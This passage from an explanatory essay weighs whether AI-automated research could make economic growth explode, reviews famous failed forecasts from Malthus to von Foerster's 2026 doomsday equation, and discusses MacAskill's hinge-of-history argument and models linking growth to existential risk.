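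(λ/β) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from more efficient software)

They estimate λ/β at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score. With λ/β at 1, progress would accelerate only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubled research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

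Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

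With the 9% figure, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. Feedback of that strength would not sustain acceleration. But if staff and computing power kept growing at a constant rate, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from employees' own estimates. It also covers people's work, while research effort also includes computing power, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year. If most of the gain came from the newest models, the latest points could be worth more than 15% each.

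The threshold is even less certain than the 9%. Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimate that software efficiency improves between 2.5-fold (for the largest systems) and tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the threshold is about 18% per point with the lowest estimate and 7% with the highest, in which case Anthropic's reported gain would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for determining which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

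Other measures of automated research also show rapid change, but they don't show whether it could bring back accelerating growth. Anthropic reports that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI systems can also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

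This uneven record makes a narrow acceleration plausible. AI could keep getting better at tasks whose answers computers can check, such as making software run faster, while improving slowly at most other work. Even that acceleration might be short. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

### Effects on the wider economy

So far, AI has had little measurable effect on total output. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or about half a percentage point a year.

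The recent recovery in American output per hour is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up technological progress, because much of the recovery came from more investment and more intensive use of workers and machines.

Economists disagree widely even about the next decade. In two 2024 forecasts that Jones and Tonetti discuss, Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7 points. Even the higher forecast would raise productivity by only about 7% in ten years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's work, though it forecasts large changes in particular areas such as health.

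If machines still do only part of the work, both sides should expect small effects now. In the weak-links model, most of the gain comes when machines take over the last few essential tasks. Current statistics are therefore evidence against a growth explosion in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about one in the 2040s.

### Observations that would favour each side

Growth rates may take a long time to settle the dispute. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything grows for 75 years at almost the same rate as one that never does.

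The share of income that goes to owners of capital may be more informative. In the same model, it rises towards 100% if machines take over every task and falls towards zero if some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti's figures show it rising from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. That rise is consistent with full automation, but much of it came before AI could do useful research, so it probably had other causes.

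Evidence from inside AI companies could arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, with AI agents possibly standing in for extra staff. If extra AI researchers speed up progress while computing power stays fixed, the need to run experiments is not yet a serious bottleneck, but if they add little, chips are probably the limit. A slowdown in chip production would provide a similar test. If software progress kept accelerating through it, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback.

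If tasks that machines can't do well limit growth in the wider economy, prices for automated services would fall and a growing share of spending would go to work that people still do. Explosive growth would require machines to take over physical work too, including building more machines. The clearest sign of it would be a rich country, with no catching up left to do, growing by more than 10% a year for several years.

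## How past predictions about the end of growth fared

People have been predicting the end of modern growth for almost as long as it has existed, and a few have predicted that it would accelerate without limit. Many of the dates they gave have passed. Most of the famous forecasts failed, usually because the forecaster extended a trend past the point where its cause changed.

### Two forecasts of famine

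Population doubled about every 25 years in the eighteenth-century United States, where land was plentiful. Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that any unchecked population would grow this fast, but that farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the harvest every 25 years. He estimated Britain's population at seven million. After a century of doubling, it would reach 112 million, but the harvest would feed only 35 million.

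Malthus used the figure of 112 million people in Britain to show that something must hold population down, whether later marriage, famine, disease or war. He did not expect the population to grow that large. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) explains that if resources grow linearly and population grows exponentially, population soon reaches the limit of its resources.

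Malthus's premises turned out to be wrong. Better seeds, fertiliser and machines made harvests grow exponentially, as population did, and richer people began to have fewer children. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, Britain had about 35 million people by 1900, most of them well fed. Malthus had thought its farms could feed that many, but by then the country imported most of its wheat. Over the following century, world population rose from 1.6 to 6.1 billion and grain production from 400 million to 1.9 billion tons, so grain per person rose by about a quarter. Malthus's theory fits the centuries before him much better, as English wages after the Black Death show.

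The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made a similar forecast with a much closer date. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s and 1980s, regardless of any emergency programmes (quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). Famines in those two decades killed several million people. Ehrlich later pointed to the far larger number who died of diseases that hunger had made worse, but most of those deaths came from poverty, not from the worldwide food shortage he had forecast.

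Hektoen International, a medical history journal, concludes that Malthus and Ehrlich both underestimated human inventiveness. The mistake is easier to excuse in Malthus, because India had already imported 18,000 tons of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico two years before Ehrlich's book came out. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

### Coal and oil

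In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated what would happen if Britain's coal use kept growing by 3.5% a year. Output would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. By 1970 the country would have used 103 billion tons, more than the 84 billion that a leading geologist thought miners could reach. Jevons argued that long before then, deeper mines would make coal expensive and industry would move abroad, above all to the United States, so he did not predict that Britain would run out of coal.

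British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and had fallen to about 190 million by 1961, with well over half of the geologist's estimated 84 billion tons still in the ground. Jevons was right that the growth rate could not last and that the United States would overtake Britain as an industrial power. But British living standards kept rising because oil and gas replaced coal for many uses. Jevons had considered petroleum and dismissed it as scarcer than coal.

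Hubbert's 1956 paper on fossil fuels contains a more successful forecast. He assumed that the United States would eventually produce 150 to 200 billion barrels of oil and drew a bell-shaped production curve for each total, with peaks in about 1965 and 1970. Production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. Then new drilling methods made it possible to extract oil from shale rock that Hubbert's totals had left out. Output passed the old record in 2018 and has since exceeded 13 million barrels a day.

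In the same paper, Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 the world produced about twice that, and output was still rising. His method can date a peak when the estimate of total recoverable oil is nearly right and extraction techniques stay much the same, but his estimate for the world was far too low.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

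The economist Julian Simon believed that people would always respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. After ten years, Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

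World population grew by almost 900 million over the decade, yet all five prices fell, as Bauch recounts in *The Bomb That Never Went Off*. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the metals had lost 58% of their value.

Simon's reasoning explains part of the result. Glass fibre, for example, was replacing copper in telephone cables. He was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation, and tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement to support its price collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time.

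The wager is good evidence that a population can grow for ten years without making metals more expensive. But prices over a single decade depend heavily on recessions, wars and how many mines have recently opened, so the wager is poor evidence about long-run scarcity.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 trends that included higher temperatures and more carbon dioxide in the air by 2004. Simon refused because the list measured the state of the environment, while his claim was about human welfare. Temperatures and carbon dioxide levels both continued to rise. Like the economists' objection to World3, Simon's argument is little reassurance about damage that nobody pays for.

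### Hansen's secular stagnation

Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, feared that investment rather than resources would run short. In his 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, he argued that businesses had invested heavily in the nineteenth century because of new inventions, new territory and a growing population. The American frontier had since closed, and population growth fell from 17 million in the 1920s to 9 million in the 1930s. Unless new industries or government spending filled the gap, people would try to save more than businesses wanted to invest. The result would be "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and lasting unemployment, a condition he called secular stagnation.

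Unemployment fell from about 19% in 1938 to less than 2% during the Second World War. It stayed fairly low afterwards, and American productivity grew faster in the middle of the century than at any time before or since. Hansen had treated the low birth rate of the Depression as permanent, but the population grew by 28 million in the 1950s. He also underestimated how much investment cars, electrical appliances and suburban housing would require. His theory held up better than his forecast, since enormous government spending did end the slump.

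### The day population was to become infinite

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated the population in any year by raising the number of years left until late 2026 to the power 0.99, then dividing 179 billion by the result. The table compares their equation's results with United Nations mid-year estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Difference from equation |
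|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +11% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | +4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | −12% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | −38% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | −72% |

About 8.33 billion people were alive on Friday 13 November 2026, the date when the equation gives an infinite population. This estimate starts from the 8.30 billion that Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives for 1 July and applies its growth rate of 0.83% a year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for July, 8.2 billion.

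Writers date the break in the trend differently because they measure different things. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s, close to when the population growth rate fell below the curve. Population itself fell below the curve only around 1993, the date the historian Alan MacEachern gives in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

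The date was partly a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then decided it would be "squeezed" instead. Von Foerster kept up the act so well that he wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was also a joke.

Demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But it did better than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead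 of Schedule".

Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that their forecast extended two thousand years of data by only 4%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Both points made the forecast look safer than it was, because the data covered only about five doublings of population and that extension would have had to contain infinitely many.

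The trend broke because births fell. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that the 1960 paper recommended. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay Nautilus describes, thinks the paper mistook the conditions of its time for permanent ones. He notes that someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

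### Forecasts of rapid growth

Economists have made the same mistake with output. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook, suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The Soviet Union was growing quickly by investing a large share of its output and moving farm workers into factories. Such growth slows as a country runs short of farm workers to move and each new factory adds less. The 1980 edition put the date between 2002 and 2012, so the forecast had moved back by about as many years as had passed, much as the peak in World3 has. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

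Forecasts of a growth explosion have also been wrong about timing. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. Two of the dates Hanson calculated for the next growth mode had already passed when he published them.

### Keynes on living standards

John Maynard Keynes made a much better forecast at the start of the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected capital to keep accumulating and techniques to keep improving. By the early 2020s, output per person was about four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain and five and a half times in the United States.

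Keynes's range implied growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year, so he was in effect predicting that the growth of the previous century would continue. He assumed no major wars and no large rise in population. The world then had another major war and its population roughly quadrupled, so living standards depended less on these conditions than he had thought.

Keynes expected a working week of about 15 hours, but employees in rich countries still work around twice that. They have used more of their added wealth to buy goods and services, and less to work shorter hours, than he expected.

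### How much weight the record deserves

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people are more likely to retell a bold forecast that failed than a dull one that succeeded. For example, few people outside Canada remember the inshore fishermen of Newfoundland who warned in the 1980s that the cod were disappearing. Government scientists had overestimated the stock, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had fallen to about 1% of its former size. Nobody owned the fish in the sea, so no rising price protected them.

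For materials that people own and trade, the record justifies strong doubt about any forecast of a crippling shortage within a few decades. Jevons, Ehrlich and, on world oil, Hubbert all underestimated new supplies or substitutes. But their failures hardly affect the argument that growth must end within thousands of years. World output has doubled about seven times since the 1770s and would have to double another 234 times to reach Karnofsky's limit. His calculation already assumes that people keep finding substitutes, which allows output to keep growing toward that limit.

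Assuming that growth would continue as before worked for Keynes, but it can also produce large errors. In De Long's figures, world output grew by about 0.8% a year in the decades before 1863. Projecting that rate forward would have given a rise of about 2.2-fold over the next century, but output rose more than eightfold. A similar forecast in 1976, based on the 4.7% annual growth of the previous 15 years, would have given a 6.6-fold rise by 2017, but output rose fourfold.

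New forecasts of stagnation deserve some doubt because Hansen's failed and American productivity has so far grown faster than Gordon predicted. But Hansen worried about too little investment, so his error is not evidence against Charles Jones's argument that growth will slow when research effort stops rising. Past errors are more relevant to the population projections behind that argument. The demographer Peter McDonald says in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead. Projections were too low in the 1960s and, according to an article on Resilience, have been too high in recent years. A forecast of growth in 2100 should therefore have a wide range in both directions.

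Explosion forecasts that rest on a fitted curve deserve the most doubt. Roodman's median date of 2047 comes from essentially the same equation as the 1960 forecast of doomsday in 2026, and he thinks that forecast's failure should make anyone humble about predicting humanity's path. The record is weaker evidence against forecasts based on automated research, because these propose a new cause of acceleration instead of assuming that the old one still works. The record still justifies discounting their dates, as Good's example shows.

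Physicists are still fitting curves to population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations series had already reached that level in 2025, though Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The curve is nearly symmetrical around its peak, so it implies that population will fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062, an average fall of 1.1% a year. Only about 0.8% of the world's people now die each year, so such a fall would require almost no births or far more deaths, and the curve gives no reason to expect either.

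Other new collapse forecasts make weaker or vaguer claims. Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests* covers a model that the physicists who built it call an illustration, not a forecast. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that industrialisation began a terminal phase of human existence. Past failures are poor evidence against a claim that broad, because if civilisation had collapsed completely, no one would be reviewing past predictions. This reasoning applies only to the most extreme forecasts, since many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have recorded that he was right.

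Two centuries without a worldwide collapse of output are also too few to rule out a substantial risk. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding a collapse for two hundred years would be 37%. At 1.5% a year, it would be only about 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence that collapse has not been likely in any given decade, but a risk of 0.5% a year would still make one more likely than not within the next 140 years.

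## Whether living in a time of fast growth means living at a pivotal time

People who find the present growth rate unusual often conclude that the present is also unusually important. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011), "We live during the hinge of history." His reason was that the discoveries of the last two centuries had made the world change faster than ever. He expected people to gain even more power over their surroundings and themselves. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted the hinge claim in his books without arguing for it.

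Hanson gave more of an argument in his "dream time" essay on Overcoming Bias. Almost anyone can now talk to almost anyone else, so the whole world might make a few decisions together, for example about nuclear weapons or global warming. Some of these decisions could permanently change what later generations can do. Hanson expects our distant descendants to be scattered across space, where agreeing on anything, or destroying everyone, would be far harder. He also thinks wealth and rapid change let people today act on false beliefs without suffering much for it, so they may make the important choices badly.

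Much of Hanson's argument depends on people being connected, not on how fast their economy grows. MacAskill thinks we may remain mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread across the solar system could stay in touch, since light crosses the width of the asteroid belt in about an hour. If influence comes from belonging to a small, connected civilisation, it could last long after fast growth ends.

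### MacAskill's argument from growth

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone could do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to spend now or save. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so someone who cares equally about all future people needs a strong reason to spend it today.

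MacAskill starts from a very low probability that we are among the most influential people ever. If a hundred trillion people are still to come and we have no reason to single ourselves out, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A typical successful medical trial provides evidence about three times as likely. MacAskill also warns that people overrate the importance of events around them. In the third century BC, for example, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

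MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument for the opposing view, that the present is a pivotal time. The long-run future may depend on how people handle a few critical technologies, such as artificial intelligence or a very dangerous weapon. If so, the faster technology advances, the more likely a society is to reach one of them in any given century. Since growth like today's cannot last 10,000 years, the fast-growing centuries all lie close together. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that they live in the most influential 10,000 years.

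The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but it is still a very large increase. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a randomly chosen 10,000-year period has a one in 100,000 chance of being the most influential.

### From ten thousand years to one century

MacAskill's main caveat is that the argument gives no reason to prefer this century to others in the next few thousand years. If we spread the 10% evenly over 100 centuries, each gets 0.1%. That is still 10,000 times the one in ten million for a random century, but it is a weak reason to act now instead of saving for later.

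An even spread makes sense only if all these centuries produce equally many new technologies. If critical technologies arrive as the economy doubles, centuries with more doublings should get a larger share. The table below compares four futures. Where growth reaches a limit, that limit is Karnofsky's 234 further doublings. The third column keeps the total at 10% whatever happens to growth. The last column gives every doubling the same chance, chosen so that 234 of them add up to 10%.

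| Growth from now on | Share of future doublings in the next 100 years | Chance for the next 100 years, total fixed at 10% | Chance for the next 100 years, same chance per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% until the limit | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2% now, halving every century | 50% | 5% | 0.09% |
| Explosion within 100 years, with 200 doublings | 85% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2% for a century, then an explosion | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

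An explosion in growth soon would raise the figure about seventyfold on either assumption. Someone who gives such an explosion a 10% chance, and otherwise expects steady growth, would put the figure for the next hundred years at about 1%. Most of that 1% comes from the forecast of an explosion, and very little comes from the current growth rate.

The case where growth fades rapidly is harder to interpret. The next hundred years would contain half of all the doublings still to come, so they would stand out from later centuries. But there would be only about four more doublings in total, and the economy might never reach a critical technology. The 5% in the table is based on the assumption that the economy is as likely to reach a critical technology within four doublings as within 234.

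Critical technologies might also be concentrated in the earlier doublings. If they all came within the next 20 doublings, the next century of steady 2% growth would account for about 14% of the total, or 1.4%. Nobody knows how such technologies are distributed, and we can't learn this from past growth. World growth also overstates how quickly new technologies arrive, because part of it is catch-up growth.

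### Making long-term plans during rapid change

MacAskill also suggests that fast growth might reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future. In a stable world, they can fund projects that take centuries to pay off, which most people neglect because they want results sooner. These projects fail more often when technology changes unpredictably. For example, a trust founded in 1880 to improve stables for city horses would have lost its purpose within about fifty years.

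This is a good objection to plans that depend on conditions in the far future, but many attempts to influence the future don't depend on them. For example, preventing a nuclear war doesn't require forecasting technology in 2300, because the benefit begins immediately and lasts as long as civilisation does.

MacAskill's own view of history also suggests that stability matters less than knowledge. He thinks a well-educated European in 1600, whose world changed far more slowly than ours, had much less influence than we do. That person knew nothing about the risk from asteroids and probably held moral beliefs that most people now reject. The objection is stronger if we compare ourselves with people in a future period of slow growth, who could have both stability and better knowledge.

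### What "influential" means

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies that MacAskill changed the question. Parfit thought the present important because humanity's survival is uncertain, but MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that a vast number of people will live after us. If we knew that humanity would survive, we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century.

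Allowing for extinction makes MacAskill's starting probability much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, the average person alive today has a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. The overall chance is therefore at least 10% of that, or one in 77,000. MacAskill's figure is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are still to come. The possibility of a huge future population barely lowers the average probability, because most of that average comes from futures with few people.

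The effect is even larger for centuries than for individuals. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that no later century will be more influential. This matters to someone deciding whether to save, since there might be nobody left to save for, but being the most influential remaining century only because no others follow is hardly what Parfit meant.

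Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, yet he seems to count efforts to change a society's values as direct spending. If anything done for distant results counted as investment, all spending on the long-run future would be investment, and no opportunity for such spending could make a time influential.

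This ambiguity weakens MacAskill's argument that later people will have more influence because knowledge keeps growing. The good that people can do by investing may have grown as quickly as the good they can do by spending. In that case, the upward trend would give no reason to save.

The argument from growth can survive these objections because it depends only on the claim that more of the future is decided per century when technology advances quickly. But much of the future can be decided in a century whose people have little influence in MacAskill's sense. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history but had no way of knowing it, and so could not have used resources to improve the future.

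### The premises that growth figures leave out

Getting from fast growth to unusual influence takes at least four further premises:

- Some technologies, already here or still to come, can decide how the long-run future goes.
- Their effects last, because extinction is permanent or because whoever controls a technology can keep their own values in force indefinitely.
- Much of what they decide gets decided soon, and not in one of the many later centuries that could also grow quickly.
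- People now can tell which actions would help, and later people could not do more good with resources saved for them.

The growth record is mainly evidence about when a pivotal time occurs, and even for that purpose it must be combined with a forecast. Extinction would clearly be permanent, but permanent control over a civilisation's values is much more speculative, since no ruler or religion has come close to achieving it.

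Karnofsky tries to supply these premises by arguing that machines able to automate research could arrive this century, and that the explosion in growth they caused could lead to a civilisation stable enough to preserve its values for a very long time. This century is probably among the 80 fastest-growing, which makes his conclusion that it is pivotal less surprising but isn't the main evidence for it.

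MacAskill objected in 2020 that arguments of this kind were informal and had received little criticism from outsiders. Rapid progress in AI has since made the premise about timing easier to defend, and MacAskill himself has co-written a paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion. But that progress does not show that AI's effects would be permanent, or that people now know how to improve them.

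### Explosion, stagnation and collapse

An explosion in growth within a few decades would give people alive now the best claim to unusual influence. Most of the technologies that will ever matter might arrive within one lifetime, and only people alive shortly beforehand could prepare for them. Growth would then have to slow, which might make it easier to preserve whatever institutions had emerged. But very rapid change would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes, so even the people living through it might not be able to steer it. If the explosion came in 2400 instead, people living shortly before then would have the most influence, and we might do best to pass resources on to them.

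If growth fades within a century or two, the last few centuries will stand out sharply from everything before and after, but the present will probably be less pivotal than if growth continues. People will still have nuclear weapons and whatever other dangerous technology exists by then. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 37%, and every generation would have similar opportunities to reduce that risk. Acting early would protect more years, but later generations would know more and could plan further ahead.

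If a collapse this century kills everyone or is otherwise permanent, the people who could have prevented it had enormous influence, whether or not they used it. If civilisation recovers, history might contain several periods of industrial growth, and ours would be only one of them.

MacAskill thinks recovery is very likely even after a disaster that destroyed advanced civilisation, because farming began independently in several places and farming societies took only thousands of years to industrialise. He also notes that a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, has 1.2 billion tons of recoverable coal, more than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. A reader of Overcoming Bias worries that, after a long decline, the lack of cheap fossil fuels might permanently limit growth. The coal in that mine suggests that people could industrialise again, but not that they would get back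 to today's level of output.

### Whether faster growth raises the total risk

If people now do have unusual influence, they could use it to speed up or slow down growth. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) suggests that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. Aschenbrenner adds that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall quickly.

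Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate the risk of having dangerous technology from the risk of developing it. They call these state risk and transition risk. Either way, if X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years, then

chance of never having a catastrophe = e^(−X)

Suppose all the risk of catastrophe is state risk, which depends only on the current level of technology. If people spend 200 years at levels that carry a risk of 0.2% a year, their chance of avoiding catastrophe in that time is 67%. If technology advances twice as fast, they spend only 100 years at those levels and the chance is 82%. Stagnation at those levels would eventually make a catastrophe certain, because the yearly risk would never end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to returning the world to its condition in 1924 over and over. The yearly risk might have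 been lower then, but each replay would repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think greater wealth could bring this about. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In their model, risk first rises with technology and then falls. It falls fast enough only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of a little extra consumption, which they consider realistic.

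They illustrate this with a simulation in which technology advances by 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

Faster growth is less clearly safe if developing new technology is itself dangerous. In Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries a fixed risk. Speeding up growth only brings the same risks sooner, while stopping permanently avoids the later ones. Faster growth does increase the total risk if running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running them one after another.

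When both kinds of risk are present, an intermediate growth rate can be the safest. Suppose existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year. Developing new technology adds another 0.1% a year at 2% growth, and this added risk quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles. The total risk per doubling of the economy is then lowest at 2% growth. At 4% growth, the yearly risk is 0.5% instead of 0.2%, but the economy doubles in half the time, so the risk per doubling is a quarter higher. At 1% growth, the yearly risk is 0.125%, but the economy takes twice as long to double, so the risk per doubling is again a quarter higher.

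In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high. The reason, according to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that growing too slowly always has a downside while existing technology is dangerous.

These results assume that technology advances evenly and that governments respond sensibly. If safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the economy, faster growth can make technology advance more quickly than they do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which accelerating technology in this way reduces the chance of survival from a positive number to zero.

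A comment in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. If rivalry is the main source of risk, greater wealth may do little to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

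The risk of extinction may also keep rising as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the yearly risk rises by a fixed amount each time consumption doubles. In this model, extinction eventually becomes certain if consumption keeps growing, and faster growth only makes it happen sooner.

Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, argues that stagnation might be better if risk is low now but would become very high before falling. At a constant risk of 0.01% a year, a stagnant civilisation would last 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years could reasonably prefer that to a 50% chance of extinction this century followed by lasting safety, but someone who gives equal weight to the next billion years could not.

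Even where faster growth is safer overall, safety may deserve more attention. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) starts from the same effect of wealth but concludes that, as societies get richer, they should give more weight to safety relative to faster growth.

Slowing down can also help if people use the time to make later technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that faces a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, and continues that research alongside later development, the risk falls to 8%. That figure depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The reduction of 67 percentage points is far larger than the 0.7 points from leaping ten years ahead in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, partly because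 Gan assumes a much higher initial risk.
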